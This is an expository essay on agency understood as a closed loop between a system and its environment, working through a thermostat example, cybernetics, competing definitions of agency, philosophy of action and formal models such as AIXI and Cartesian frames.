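# Agency as a closed loop of input, action and output, and whether a resource-bounded system can sustain one

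## What does it mean for a system and its environment to form a closed loop?

In artificial intelligence, biology and philosophy, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings and responds to them. Many definitions describe a cycle in which what the agent does affects what it senses later, and what it senses affects what it does next. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) starts from the view that agents are, at minimum, entities that are influenced by past observations and act to influence future ones. Control engineers, who build machines that hold a temperature or speed steady, call such a cycle a closed loop. People, animals and robots all run these cycles with limited resources. Their senses pick up limited detail, their reactions take time, their memory fills up and their activity uses energy. Whether those limits are compatible with agency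 depends on what the loop requires, and a household thermostat can illustrate most of these requirements.

### One cycle of a thermostat

A thermostat is a thermometer joined to a switch. Suppose that one governs a gas furnace in a house with a target of 65°F while it is 50°F outside, as in an example from Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter. Every five minutes the thermostat takes a reading. Below 64°F it sends "on" to the furnace, above 66°F it sends "off", and in between it repeats its last command. Suppose also that five minutes of burning raise the temperature by one degree, and that five minutes without the furnace lower it by half a degree, since a well-insulated house cools more slowly than the furnace warms it. One full cycle then looks like this:

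| Time | 6:00 | 6:05 | 6:10 | 6:15 | 6:20 | 6:25 | 6:30 | 6:35 | 6:40 | 6:45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (°F) | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.5 | 66.5 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 64.0 | 63.5 |
| Command | on | on | on | off | off | off | off | off | off | on |

A thermostat and the room it heats form a closed loop because each command helps determine the readings on which later commands depend. At 6:00 the reading is low, so the thermostat sends "on". The gas valve opens, the furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it, and the warmer room raises the next reading. At 6:15 the reading passes the upper limit, and the thermostat sends "off". Heat then leaks out through the walls, and by 6:45 the room is back to its 6:00 temperature.

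An *observation* is a signal from the environment to the agent, here the thermostat's temperature reading, and an *action* is a signal from the agent to the environment, here "on" or "off". (Whether a thermostat is an agent is disputed, but the terms fit it.) The action is the command, not the heat. According to the textbook chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, an agent controls only the message it sends to its actuators, the parts that do the physical work, and these can be slow or broken.

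The *interface* is the set of possible actions together with the set of possible observations. If the thermometer works in half-degree steps from 40°F to 71.5°F, this interface has 64 observations and two actions. Abel and colleagues require at least two of each. A thermostat that could only send "on" could not make a difference by its choice of command.

The *history* is the sequence of actions and observations exchanged so far, and a *policy* is a rule that gives the next action, or its probabilities, for each history. A thermostat's policy needs only the latest reading and the last command. The reading is 65.5°F at both 6:10 and 6:25, but the commands differ. The last command matters because the thermostat switches the furnace on and off at different temperatures, which stops the furnace from flicking on and off around 65°F.

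### Breaking the loop

A timer that replaced the thermostat and ran the furnace from 6:00 to 8:00 would still heat the room, and a thermometer on the wall would show the effect, but no reading could alter the schedule. The house would overheat on mild mornings and stay cold on bitter ones. This is *open-loop* control, in which actions follow a plan fixed in advance and do not depend on observations.

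The loop can also break outside the thermostat. If the wire to the furnace snaps, the thermostat keeps reading and switching by the same policy, but its commands no longer affect what it reads. Since the loop can open without any change to the device, a closed loop is a property of a system together with its environment. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of an online companion to a control textbook, similarly defines a loop as closed when two systems form a cycle of connections and open when something interrupts the cycle.

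The benefit of the return path can be calculated for a simplified cruise control, which Pearson's chapter treats in detail. One degree of throttle adds 10 mph to the car's speed, and a 1% climb takes away 5 mph. An open-loop controller for 65 mph sets the throttle to 6.5 degrees and leaves it there, so the car holds 65 mph on a level road but drops to 60 mph on a 1% climb.

A closed-loop controller measures the speed *y* and sets the throttle to *u* = 10(*r* − *y*), where *r* is the desired speed. The car itself obeys *y* = 10*u* − 5*w*, where *w* is the grade in percent. Combining the two equations gives

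*y* = (100*r* − 5*w*) / 101.

The same climb now slows the car by about 0.05 mph instead of 5. On a flat road, however, the car settles at 64.4 mph instead of 65, and the open-loop controller does better there as long as the road stays flat and the car responds exactly as its designer assumed. Engineers usually correct the shortfall by setting the reference slightly high. Feedback can also do harm. A public-address system forms a closed loop when its microphone picks up sound from its loudspeakers, and it squeals if too much of that sound returns.

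### A chain in time

Each influence in a closed loop runs forward in time, so no event causes its own past. The temperature reading at 6:00 affects the command at 6:00, which affects the reading at 6:05, which affects the command at 6:05. Abel and colleagues write the interaction as A₁O₁, A₂O₂ and so on, where A is an action and O is an observation, and they put the action first purely for convenience. In a diagram, the temperature and the command appear to determine each other only because a single box marked "temperature" stands for all the temperatures of the day.

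Dividing time into steps requires some care, though. In *Living Control Systems*, a collection of papers that apply control theory to behaviour, Powers (1989) objected to the way psychologists treated the loop as a sequence in which a stimulus causes a response, which then causes the next stimulus. The cruise control example supports this objection. Suppose the car instantly reached the speed set by the throttle, and the controller corrected the throttle once a second. A car 1 mph below its resting speed would be 100 mph above it a second later, and 10,000 mph below it a second after that.

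Real cars gather speed gradually. If in each interval the car covers only a hundredth of the way to the speed the throttle would eventually give, the same controller shrinks the deviation to a hundredth of its size at every step. So the chain correctly shows what causes what, but its links have to be short compared with the time the environment takes to respond. Powers drew the stronger conclusion that one must treat the loop as a whole. That is right for finding where a loop settles, and solving the two cruise-control equations together is a way of treating the loop as a whole.

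### From the reflex arc to the control of perception

People built self-regulating devices long before anyone thought that animals and people work in loops. Around 1620 Cornelis Drebbel designed an incubator in which alcohol expanded as it warmed, raising a float that lowered a damper over the fire.

In *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), the philosopher John Dewey criticised the standard account of behaviour, which ran in one direction from sensation through a central process to movement. In the usual example, a child sees a candle, reaches for it, gets burned and pulls back. Dewey replied that the episode begins with looking, and that movements of the body, head and eyes already determine what the child sees. As the child reaches, sight guides the hand, so the eyes must stay on the candle. The burn then changes what such a light means to the child. Dewey called this process "a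 circuit, not an arc". His new claim was that an agent's observations are partly its own doing. Even a sudden noise is a different experience for someone reading a book than for someone keeping watch in the dark.

In *Theoretical Biology*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1926) described the parts of the loop, which Dewey had not done. In his "function-circle", a feature of some object affects an animal's receptors, one internal organ sorts the impressions, a second arranges the response, and the effectors act back on the object. The circle is in principle always closed, however crude the signal. Even a whiff of an enemy can set off a complete flight. For the highest animals, von Uexküll added a second circle inside the nervous system, through which an animal's own movements become part of what it senses.

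Von Uexküll's lasting contribution was the idea that each species has its own interface. *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (von Uexküll, 1934) describes how a tick picks out butyric acid from everything else around it. An animal's environment consists of what it perceives and what it can affect, so the environments of two animals in the same meadow may overlap very little. Von Uexküll took this as a reason not to treat animals as machines.

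*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) analyses animals and machines in the same way. The essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device to forecast the position of enemy aircraft (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). It ties purpose to negative feedback, in which the difference between the present state and the goal controls the behaviour and reduces it when it would overshoot. A target-seeking torpedo works this way, as does a hand carrying a glass of water to the mouth. In patients with damage to the cerebellum, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches the mouth, just as a badly damped machine does. The essay argues that purpose had been discredited chiefly because people took it to require a cause later than its effect. Negative feedback requires no such cause, because the difference between state and goal already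 exists when it affects the behaviour.

A closed loop may open for a while. A snake's strike is so fast that nerve impulses from the eye probably could not reach the muscles in time to correct it. The strike runs open loop even if the rest of the hunt does not, so whether a loop counts as closed depends partly on the time span considered.

In the 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, Powers held that behaviour is the process by which organisms control their own sensory input. A thermostat, for example, keeps changing its commands so that its reading stays within a few degrees. It controls that reading rather than the warmth of the house, so a thermostat next to a roaring fireplace will leave other rooms cold. In a story from Pearson's chapter, a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory is told to keep a reading below 300 degrees, and lowers only the reading, by holding the thermometer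 under the cold tap.

Powers also proposed a test in which an observer guesses which quantity a system controls, disturbs it, and compares the effect with what physics predicts for a system that does nothing. In one of Powers's illustrations, a sideways force of one kilogram should raise a soldier's hanging arm by about 30 degrees, but the arm moves by only one degree, so its position is probably under control. Powers was less careful in the polemic around the thesis. Lindsay (1974), reviewing the book in *Science*, agreed that stimulus-response models were still common but denied that they were as universal as Powers claimed. The snake's strike is also hard to reconcile with the claim about "all behaviour", unless one follows Powers's advice to watch on a time scale slow enough for such episodes to blur into the background.

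### Counting influence in bits

None of these writers could say how strongly an action and an observation depend on each other. The usual unit for that comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The *entropy* of a variable is the uncertainty about its value, measured in bits:

H(X) = − Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, because its result is easier to guess.

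*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. It is written as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. For example, a faulty display may report the result of a hidden fair coin toss with a random error one time in ten. The viewer's uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit before looking at the display and 0.469 bits afterwards, because the display might be wrong. The coin and the display therefore share 0.531 bits. A display that is wrong half of the time shares no information with the coin, but one that is always wrong shares the full bit, because the viewer can reverse what it shows.

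Mutual information is symmetric, so we can't tell from the value 0.531 which variable is the copy. If a coin toss each morning decides whether the timer runs the furnace, the toss and the later temperature may share nearly one bit. The loop is still open, because the timer receives no temperature readings. To tell the two directions apart, we need another quantity, directed information, which takes the order of events into account.

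### Four limits and three questions

A loop can run short of four resources. *Bandwidth* is how much information can cross the interface at each step. A choice between two commands carries at most 1 bit, and one of 64 possible readings carries at most 6 bits. Bandwidth limits animals too. Rosenblueth and colleagues put the fastest nerve fibres at about a thousand impulses per second, and observed that the eye compensates by using about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods in parallel. *Time* is the delay between an observation and the action taken in response. The runaway car shows what happens when corrections are too infrequent to keep up with the environment.

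*Memory* limits how much of the history a policy can use. One reading and one command have 128 possible combinations, or 7 bits, so a complete record of the thermostat's history would grow by 2,016 bits a day indefinitely. The thermostat stores only one bit, its last command. *Energy* powers the loop, and the furnace must produce more heat than the house loses on the coldest day of the year. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early retrospective on cybernetics, dismissed energy as immaterial, arguing that information is what travels around the circuit. This is true of the signals but not of the furnace.

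A system with such limits can still form a closed loop, as a thermostat does with two commands and one bit of memory. But it may not act well in that loop. A furnace too weak for January still forms a closed loop with the house but cannot keep the room warm. Even a system that controls its environment well may be unable to keep the loop going. A thermostat may hold a room near 65°F all winter, but it does not pay the gas bill or repair its own wiring, so the loop lasts only as long as somebody else does these things.

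## Which definitions of agency rest on the loop, and what do they add to it?

A thermostat forms a closed loop with the room it heats, yet many people would hesitate to call it an agent. Definitions of agency differ largely in what they require besides the loop, and some don't require a loop at all. *Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, quotes several from artificial intelligence and robotics. The loosest of these, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. It doesn't require the actions to affect what the agent perceives. Franklin and Graesser, who reviewed many such definitions in 1996, do require this. Their autonomous agent senses and acts over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and so as to affect what it senses later. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026),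 a working paper co-written by the philosopher Peter Railton, starts from the output side, with the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents.

Five cases show how the definitions differ. A rock rolls down a hillside, knocking against bumps. A thermostat controls a furnace. A bacterium swims towards food by changing how often its flagella, the filaments that propel it, reverse their rotation. A person lies asleep. Another person memorises a route across a room, puts on a blindfold and walks it without correcting for anything they feel or hear on the way.

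### Influence in both directions

Abel and colleagues start from the least demanding of the loop-based definitions. They call the influence of observations on actions plasticity and the influence of actions on observations empowerment, and they speculate that a system with some of each is an agent. The thermostat and the bacterium easily meet this definition. So does the sleeper, who breathes faster when carbon dioxide builds up in the blood and so clears the gas. The blindfold walk does not meet it, at least while the walk lasts. Abel and colleagues prove that a system has no plasticity if its actions follow a preset sequence, or depend only on how many steps have gone by or on its own earlier actions.

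The rock is a harder case. Each bump deflects it, and the deflection determines which bump it hits next. If the knocks count as observations and the rock's pushes against the slope count as actions, then the rock and the slope influence each other, and the definition allows this description.

The definition is also symmetric. Abel and colleagues point out that swapping the actions with the observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. The house then becomes an agent that observes "on" and "off" and acts by producing temperatures. We can therefore use two-way influence to establish that two things are in a loop, but not to determine which of them is the agent.

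### A target, and a search for ways to reach it

A definition from AI safety research adds a target. It defines an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of that behaviour, in a way that moves the combined system of device and surroundings towards a target configuration across a wide variety of surroundings. A thermostat, for example, brings a room to about 65°F on both mild and cold mornings. A rock rolling downhill fits the definition less well. Although it reaches the bottom from many starting points, as if that were its target, a ditch halfway down would hold it for good, whereas a hiker heading for the valley would climb out.

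Self-driving cars can use more or less machinery to reach a target. A car whose engineers have programmed every turn in advance runs open loop, like a furnace on a timer. It is a *non-adaptive* system, as is the blindfold walk. A car that edges left whenever a vehicle comes too close on its right is *adaptive*, like the thermostat. It applies a fixed rule to whatever its sensors register.

A *two-level adaptive system* adds a search. The car simulates many plans for the next few seconds, checks whether each would cause a collision or bring it nearer its destination, and carries out the best one. Engineers call this model-predictive control. The search is itself a loop, because it keeps adjusting a candidate plan based on the simulated results. It runs inside an outer loop, in which the car moves, the traffic responds and the sensors register the result. The two levels interfere with each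 other because other drivers react to the car, so the simulated traffic should depend on the plan that the simulation is helping to choose.

Such a car normally works out what is on the road before deciding what to do. It could search for both at once, rating every pairing of a plan with an explanation of its sensor data. With 1,000 possible explanations and 1,000 plans, it would have a million pairings to rate, compared with 2,000 candidates if it ran the searches one after the other. The joint search would also require the car to keep all its raw data and repeat much of its perception for each plan. On this account, beliefs are what the first search passes to the second.

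A tree has no such division and, as far as anyone knows, no internal search. It still regrows lost limbs, puts less growth into shaded branches and shifts its roots when its water source moves. So a system can move reliably towards a target without planning, although planning does help a car in traffic.

*Agency* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a series of essays, puts planning at the centre. It describes an agent as a chain reaction, like a fire. Fire takes in heat, fuel and oxygen and gives out more heat, which ignites more fuel. An agent takes in data, money, power and other resources that help with almost any goal, and uses them to get more. It does this by planning to put itself in a better position to plan, which Kokotajlo calls P₂B, short for "plan to P₂B better". The simplest example is someone who looks up from a phone while walking to a door. The glance shows where the doorknob is, which the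 walker needs to know to plan how to reach it.

Kokotajlo's definition adds growth to the loop. The thermostat does not qualify because it is no better equipped at 6:45 than it was at 6:00, and the bacterium does not qualify because it does not plan. Kokotajlo did not think the definition fully captured the ordinary idea of an agent. A pensioner who is spending down her savings and forgets more than she learns is still an agent, although she too gathers some information, as when she looks for a doorknob before reaching for it. Such cases matter less for Kokotajlo's main purpose, which was to explain why agents are powerful.

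Kokotajlo later relaxed the requirement of planning. A system that imitates successful systems can gather resources in much the same way, as long as it has good examples to copy. The important part is then the loop that turns resources into more resources, so a colony of bacteria that turns sugar into more bacteria becomes a borderline case.

### Finding the agent at the narrowest point

All of these definitions assume we know which part of the loop to call the agent. Another proposal is to derive the agent's boundary from the loop itself. The loop is treated as a circuit of signals running through space, and each surface that cuts the circuit is measured by how much information could cross it. The agent is the finite region inside the surface that the least information could cross, and the rest of the circuit is its environment. This is somewhat plausible for animals, because far more information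 seems to pass between the parts of a brain than between the animal and the world.

The definition works less well for the thermostat. A surface around the whole device lets through 7 bits at each step, 6 for the reading and 1 for the command. But the switch inside depends only on whether the room is below 64°F, above 66°F or in between. Those three possibilities carry about 1.6 bits, so a surface around the switch alone, which leaves the thermometer in the environment, lets through only 2.6 bits. A surface around the furnace lets through at most 2 bits, one for the command going in and at most one coming out, since the heat is either on or off. If only the signals in the loop count, the definition seems to pick out the furnace rather than the thermostat.

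The same proposal measures agency by how much a system surprises its environment, meaning how much of its output cannot be predicted from its input. According to the proposal, the loop survives only while the system and its environment keep surprising each other, so every agent must end. The thermostat is a problem here too, because its commands follow entirely from its readings and its last command. They contain no surprise in this sense, yet such loops run for decades.

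### Standards of the system's own

Barandiaran and colleagues instead look inside the system. They start from a definition they consider widely accepted, that an agent is a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they derive three conditions for agency: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

*Individuality* requires a system to set itself apart from its surroundings, as a cell does when its chemical reactions build the membrane that holds them together. A table, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because somebody treats them as one. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's boundary cannot depend on an observer, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer, and so on without end. In their view, a robot usually fails this condition because its unity comes from how its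 makers assembled it or how people use it.

*Interactional asymmetry* requires the agent to be the source of what it does. This source need not supply the energy, since a gliding bird acts when it flies somewhere even though it gets nearly all of its power from the wind. Statistical influence, judged by whether changes in the agent come before changes in the environment, is also an unreliable test. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way for all but a split second, and gravity and air dominate both descents, but only the dive is an action.

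Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker idea, that an agent *modulates* its interaction with the environment. They write it as

d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), with *p* in *Q*.

Here *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of the environment and *Q* is the set of all conditions that shape their interaction. The first two equations describe a bare loop, in which the agent and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. The third adds an asymmetry, because during some interval *T* the agent changes *p*, a part of those conditions, and the environment does not typically do the same. The diver's leg muscles change the situation from standing on rock to falling freely, and physics determines the motion after that. On flat ground the same movement would produce only a hop, so conditions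 outside the agent's control matter too. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that their account of modulation is incomplete.

*Normativity* requires that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. The tremors of Parkinson's disease begin in the patient's own body, so they satisfy the other two conditions, but they serve none of the patient's norms and nobody counts them as actions. Conversely, when a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets the kitten's need, but the mother is the one acting. For the simplest organisms, the standard is survival. Unlike a planet, which cannot fail to obey gravity, a bacterium can fail to reach food, and it dies if it fails for long enough.

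Under the full definition, an agent is a network of processes that each depend on at least one other, support at least one other, and would tend to run down without the others. The network changes its interaction with the environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going. A system is an agent only with respect to a particular interaction, so a sleeping person is an agent with respect to breathing but not with respect to the bedroom furniture.

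The thermostat switches its furnace on and off, but its thermometer and switch do not keep each other in existence, and the household sets the 65°F standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, a survey of the philosophical debate, reads the definition as requiring metabolism and concludes that it denies even minimal agency to artificial systems. This reading is stricter than the paper itself, in which Barandiaran and colleagues treat life as sufficient but not necessary for agency and allow for agency in self-sustaining networks of brain activity, habits or social practices.

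This wider reading is hard to avoid. A hunger striker acts deliberately but harms their own body, and the definition can count this as agency only if a political commitment is one of the processes that the striker's conduct maintains. Perhaps it is, but then it is harder to say what the definition excludes.

### Intention instead of feedback

Most philosophers of action start from intentional action rather than the loop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard conception takes an agent to be a being that can act intentionally. It goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). If you turn on a light and alert a burglar you didn't know was there, only turning on the light is intentional. You still did both, because they are the same event under two descriptions.

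On the standard theory, which owes most to Davidson, a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, cause the movement in the right way. Neither the conception nor the theory mentions any effect of the action on what the agent perceives later. The sleeper is an agent because he still has the capacity to act, and the blindfolded walker is an agent who is exercising that capacity. The bacterium is not an agent unless it has beliefs and desires. But a defender of the theory can treat intentional agency as one important kind among several, which makes the theory compatible with the minimal agency of bacteria.

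The phrase "in the right way" brings feedback back into the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* quotes Davidson's example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he did not let go intentionally.

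Some repairs require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. Someone who was letting go on purpose would have opened his hands differently if the rope had been sticky, and the frightened climber would not. Harry Frankfurt went further and held that a movement is an action if the person guides it while it happens, whatever caused it beforehand. As Carter explains, Frankfurt called behaviour purposive when it can be adjusted to compensate for interference. The widening of a pupil in dim light is purposive in this sense, but it is not an action because a mechanism guides it rather than the person. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, took this as a reason to give up causal theories altogether and build an account on the idea that "control identifies agency".

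An agent can guide something without constantly correcting it. In another of Frankfurt's examples, a driver coasts downhill, content with the car's speed and direction, and never touches the controls. He is still guiding the car because he would intervene if it drifted. So this philosophical version of the loop, like a policy, depends partly on what the agent would do if its observations were different.

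### Verdicts on the five cases

Barandiaran and colleagues themselves judge the bacterium to be an agent, and the verdict on the blindfold walk under Abel and colleagues' definition follows from the theorem about preset sequences. Most of the other verdicts in the table come from applying the definitions to the cases.

| Definition | Rock | Thermostat | Bacterium | Person asleep | Blindfold walk |
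|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way influence: Abel and colleagues | Yes, if knocks count as observations | Yes | Yes | Yes, through breathing | No, during the walk |
| Movement towards a target in varied surroundings | No | Yes, at one level | Yes | Yes, for body temperature | No, during the walk |
| Chain reaction of planning: Kokotajlo | No | No | No, unless planning is optional | Yes, but paused | Only as part of a longer loop |
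| Region inside the narrowest cut | Unclear | A loop, but perhaps the wrong part of it | Probably, inside its membrane | Yes, with reduced input | No, during the walk |
| Individuality, asymmetry and normativity: Barandiaran and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes, for breathing | Yes |
| Capacity for intentional action | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

No definition excludes the sleeper, in some cases because loops keep running at night and in others because the sleeper's abilities will return in the morning. The definitions are most evenly divided over the thermostat. Much of the disagreement about the blindfold walk comes from the period considered, since some definitions apply to a few seconds of movement and others to the person who is moving.

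### Is the loop too cheap?

If a thermostat can have a closed loop, the loop may be too common for us to learn much about agency from it. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) raises this worry about its own theory with an even simpler system. Two pendulum clocks hang from a beam that can move slightly. Each pendulum shakes the beam, the beam shakes the other pendulum, and in time the two pendulums swing in step. Each pendulum therefore receives movements through the beam that its own swing helped to cause.

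In the theory, the beam is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that statistically separates two parts of a system. Once we know how the beam is moving, also knowing the state of one pendulum doesn't help us predict the other's. Anything with such a blanket acts, in a very weak sense, as if it were inferring what lies on the other side. Kirchhoff and colleagues agree that this cannot be enough for autonomy and call it "mere active inference".

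To exclude systems such as pendulums, Kirchhoff and colleagues require an agent to have a model of the future. An animal that cannot swim has to avoid a riverbank before it has ever been in the water, so it needs some expectation of where each possible movement would lead and a way to choose among them. A pendulum would qualify only if it could move between beams and choose where to hang. They call this capacity "adaptive active inference" and attribute it to living things in general.

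A requirement that agents compare possible futures seems to exclude *E. coli*. Barandiaran and colleagues observe that the bacterium encounters only a concentration that rises and falls, and has no access to its own movement through space. The requirement could be loosened so that the bacterium counts as predicting more food whenever the concentration is rising. But a thermostat that responds to how fast the room is cooling predicts the temperature in the same sense, so the looser requirement would admit the machines it was meant to exclude.

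Another reply is to accept the thermostat as a very limited agent and ask how much disruption it can cope with. Suppose an electrician connects it to an air conditioner by mistake. When the room falls below 64°F, the thermostat sends "on", the room gets colder, and the thermostat keeps sending "on" all night. A person in the room would notice within the hour. Systems can be ranked by the range of surroundings in which they still reach their target, with the thermostat near the bottom and people far above it. This seems the better reply for comparing machines, but the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues are more useful to a biologist who wants to know why a cell has something at stake and a thermostat does not.

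The choice of definition also affects what limited resources can prevent. If agency requires only two-way influence, a single bit in each direction may be enough. If the definition includes a target, agency also requires some success in reaching it, so a furnace too weak for January counts against the whole heating system's agency as well as its performance. By Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, a system that cannot help to maintain itself was never an agent. The bare definition is therefore the better starting point for asking whether a bounded system can have a loop, act well in it and keep it going, because part of the answer is already built into the richer definitions.

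### Can an agent act blind?

The opposite complaint is that requiring the loop excludes too much. Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes on a stack of carbon paper to make ten copies at once. He cannot see the bottom sheet and may well doubt that the writing has reached it. If it has, he has made ten copies intentionally, with no feedback from the tenth. Haddock's *Knowledge Aided by Observation* quotes Anscombe's view that observation is "merely an aid, as the eyes are an aid in writing". A person can write a sentence with their eyes shut and still know what they are writing.

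Some evidence comes from people who lack *proprioception*, the sense of where one's limbs are. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Notes to Action*, report Yu's 2018 argument that such people still act, so this sense is needed at most for the fluency of normal movement. The argument shows that action can occur without one kind of feedback, but not without any feedback, since people with this condition can still watch their hands.

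A defender of the loop can accept all these examples, because the loop is a condition on agents over a stretch of time, and a single action may run open-loop, as a snake's strike does during a hunt. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by saying that an agent modulates its interaction at certain times and not necessarily always. Abel and colleagues also allow for it, because they measure influence between any two chosen periods. During the blindfold walk, nothing the walker hears or feels alters her next step. Over the whole afternoon, however, what she sees of the room beforehand determines the route she memorises, and the walk determines what she sees when she takes the blindfold off.

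The same argument does not apply to everything that follows a fixed plan. A furnace timer also follows a schedule that someone drew up after looking at the world, but the timer did not do the looking and will never change the schedule in response to a result. The walker, by contrast, will plan a different route next time if she hits a chair.

The harder case is a being that forms one intention and carries it out, but never observes anything. The loop-based definitions deny that it is an agent. The standard view would count it as one if it had a desire and a belief about how to satisfy that desire. But it is hard to say what could make one of its states a belief about its surroundings if those surroundings had never affected it.

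## How do formal models of agents represent the loop?

Unlike a verbal definition, a mathematical model has to specify how an agent and its environment are connected, including what each receives, what each sends and in what order. Some models include the loop in their first definition, while others have no loop until someone adds one. The best-known model from biology starts with a system whose loop has already settled into a stable pattern.

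### Two functions that feed each other

Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns from rewards, treats the agent and the environment as a pair of functions. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a very general version. At step *k*, a policy π takes the history so far and returns an action. The environment μ takes the same history plus the new action, and returns the probability of each possible observation:

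aₖ = π(a₁o₁ … aₖ₋₁oₖ₋₁)

P(oₖ) = μ(oₖ | a₁o₁ … aₖ₋₁oₖ₋₁aₖ).

Each function's output becomes part of the other's input. Hutter also describes the agent and environment as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, another carries observations back, and each machine has a private tape for its own calculations. Neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it, so causes always come before their effects.

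This model assumes that the two machines exchange signals, because the shared tapes are there whatever program either machine runs. It does not assume that either machine's output depends on the signals it receives. A furnace timer is a policy whose output never depends on its observations, and when a thermostat's wire is broken, the output of its environment never depends on its actions. Both fit the definition, although neither is part of a closed loop.

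So far the definition is symmetric, like the two-way influence of Abel and colleagues. Hutter breaks the symmetry by splitting the agent's input into an ordinary observation and a *reward*, a number whose total the agent should maximize. He does this because people will eventually be the environment and will want to decide what counts as good.

### AIXI's rule

If the agent knew μ, it could in principle calculate the best policy. AIXI is Hutter's answer for an agent that does not know μ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its decision rule in one line:

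aₖ = arg max<sub>aₖ</sub> Σ<sub>oₖrₖ</sub> … max<sub>aₘ</sub> Σ<sub>oₘrₘ</sub> [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

Here *r* is a reward and *m* is the last step of the agent's lifetime. The final sum runs over every program *q* that would output exactly these observations and rewards if it received these actions. Each program is a guess about the environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves its weight. AIXI learns by dropping programs that the history has contradicted. The bracket adds up the rewards still to come. Each earlier Σ averages over what the environment might send, and each max picks the best action given what has arrived by then.

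To see what this alternation does, suppose an agent of this kind controls a furnace for two steps and only two programs are left. In the first, "on" lights the furnace. In the second, which is three bits longer, the switch is reversed, so "off" lights it. The weights are 8 to 1, so the probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step in which the room gets warmer.

If the agent starts with "on", it expects 8/9 from the first step. It then learns from the next reading how the switch works, so it is certain of 1 from the second step, for an expected total of 17/9. Starting with "off" gives an expected total of only 10/9, so the agent sends "on". If both maximisations came before both sums, the agent would have to fix its two commands in advance. The best fixed plan is "on" twice, which is worth 16/9, or 1/9 less, because the agent can't react to what it reads. The model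 therefore represents the loop in the order of these operations as well as in the tapes, and an open-loop planner would use the same symbols in a different order.

In AIXI's formula, however, the loop looks like a tree that branches with every action and observation. AIXI keeps its complete history, and Hutter points out that if we treat each history as a state, no state ever occurs twice. The thermostat's room is back at 63.5°F by 6:45, but the history is 45 minutes longer than it was at 6:00.

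Later work has kept this set-up. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) defines the real environment and the agent's model of it in the same way. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) restates the same cycle and discounts distant rewards. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is the upper limit of a scale of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments. No machine can reach that limit, because AIXI is not computable.

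The set-up cannot represent an end to the exchange before step *m*. Hutter (2012) imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, and remarks that without a teacher it would run out of battery. But the formal model can represent a flat battery only as an environment that sends blank observations and zero rewards. The policy still picks an action at every step, because nothing in the environment can switch it off. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" and compares them to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen. The player's brain is not in the game, so nothing in the game can damage it.

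### A table of choices

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start from choices instead of signals. A *Cartesian frame* has a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of options for the environment and a set *W* of possible worlds. A function from *A* × *E* to *W* assigns a world to every pair of options. Suppose that a furnace either burns all night or stays off, and that burning raises the morning temperature by 14 degrees. If the worlds are morning temperatures, the frame is a table:

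| | Mild night | Cold night |
|---|---|---|
| **On** | 78°F | 66°F |
| **Off** | 64°F | 52°F |

The row and the column together determine the temperature, which does not then affect anyone's choice. Nothing in the table comes before or after anything else, so it cannot contain a cycle.

The table does show what the agent can bring about. According to a summary of the theory in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, an agent can *ensure* a property if one of its options guarantees it whatever the environment does. It can *prevent* the property if one of its options rules it out, and it *controls* the property if it can do both. If a room is comfortable between 60°F and 70°F, this agent can neither ensure comfort nor prevent it.

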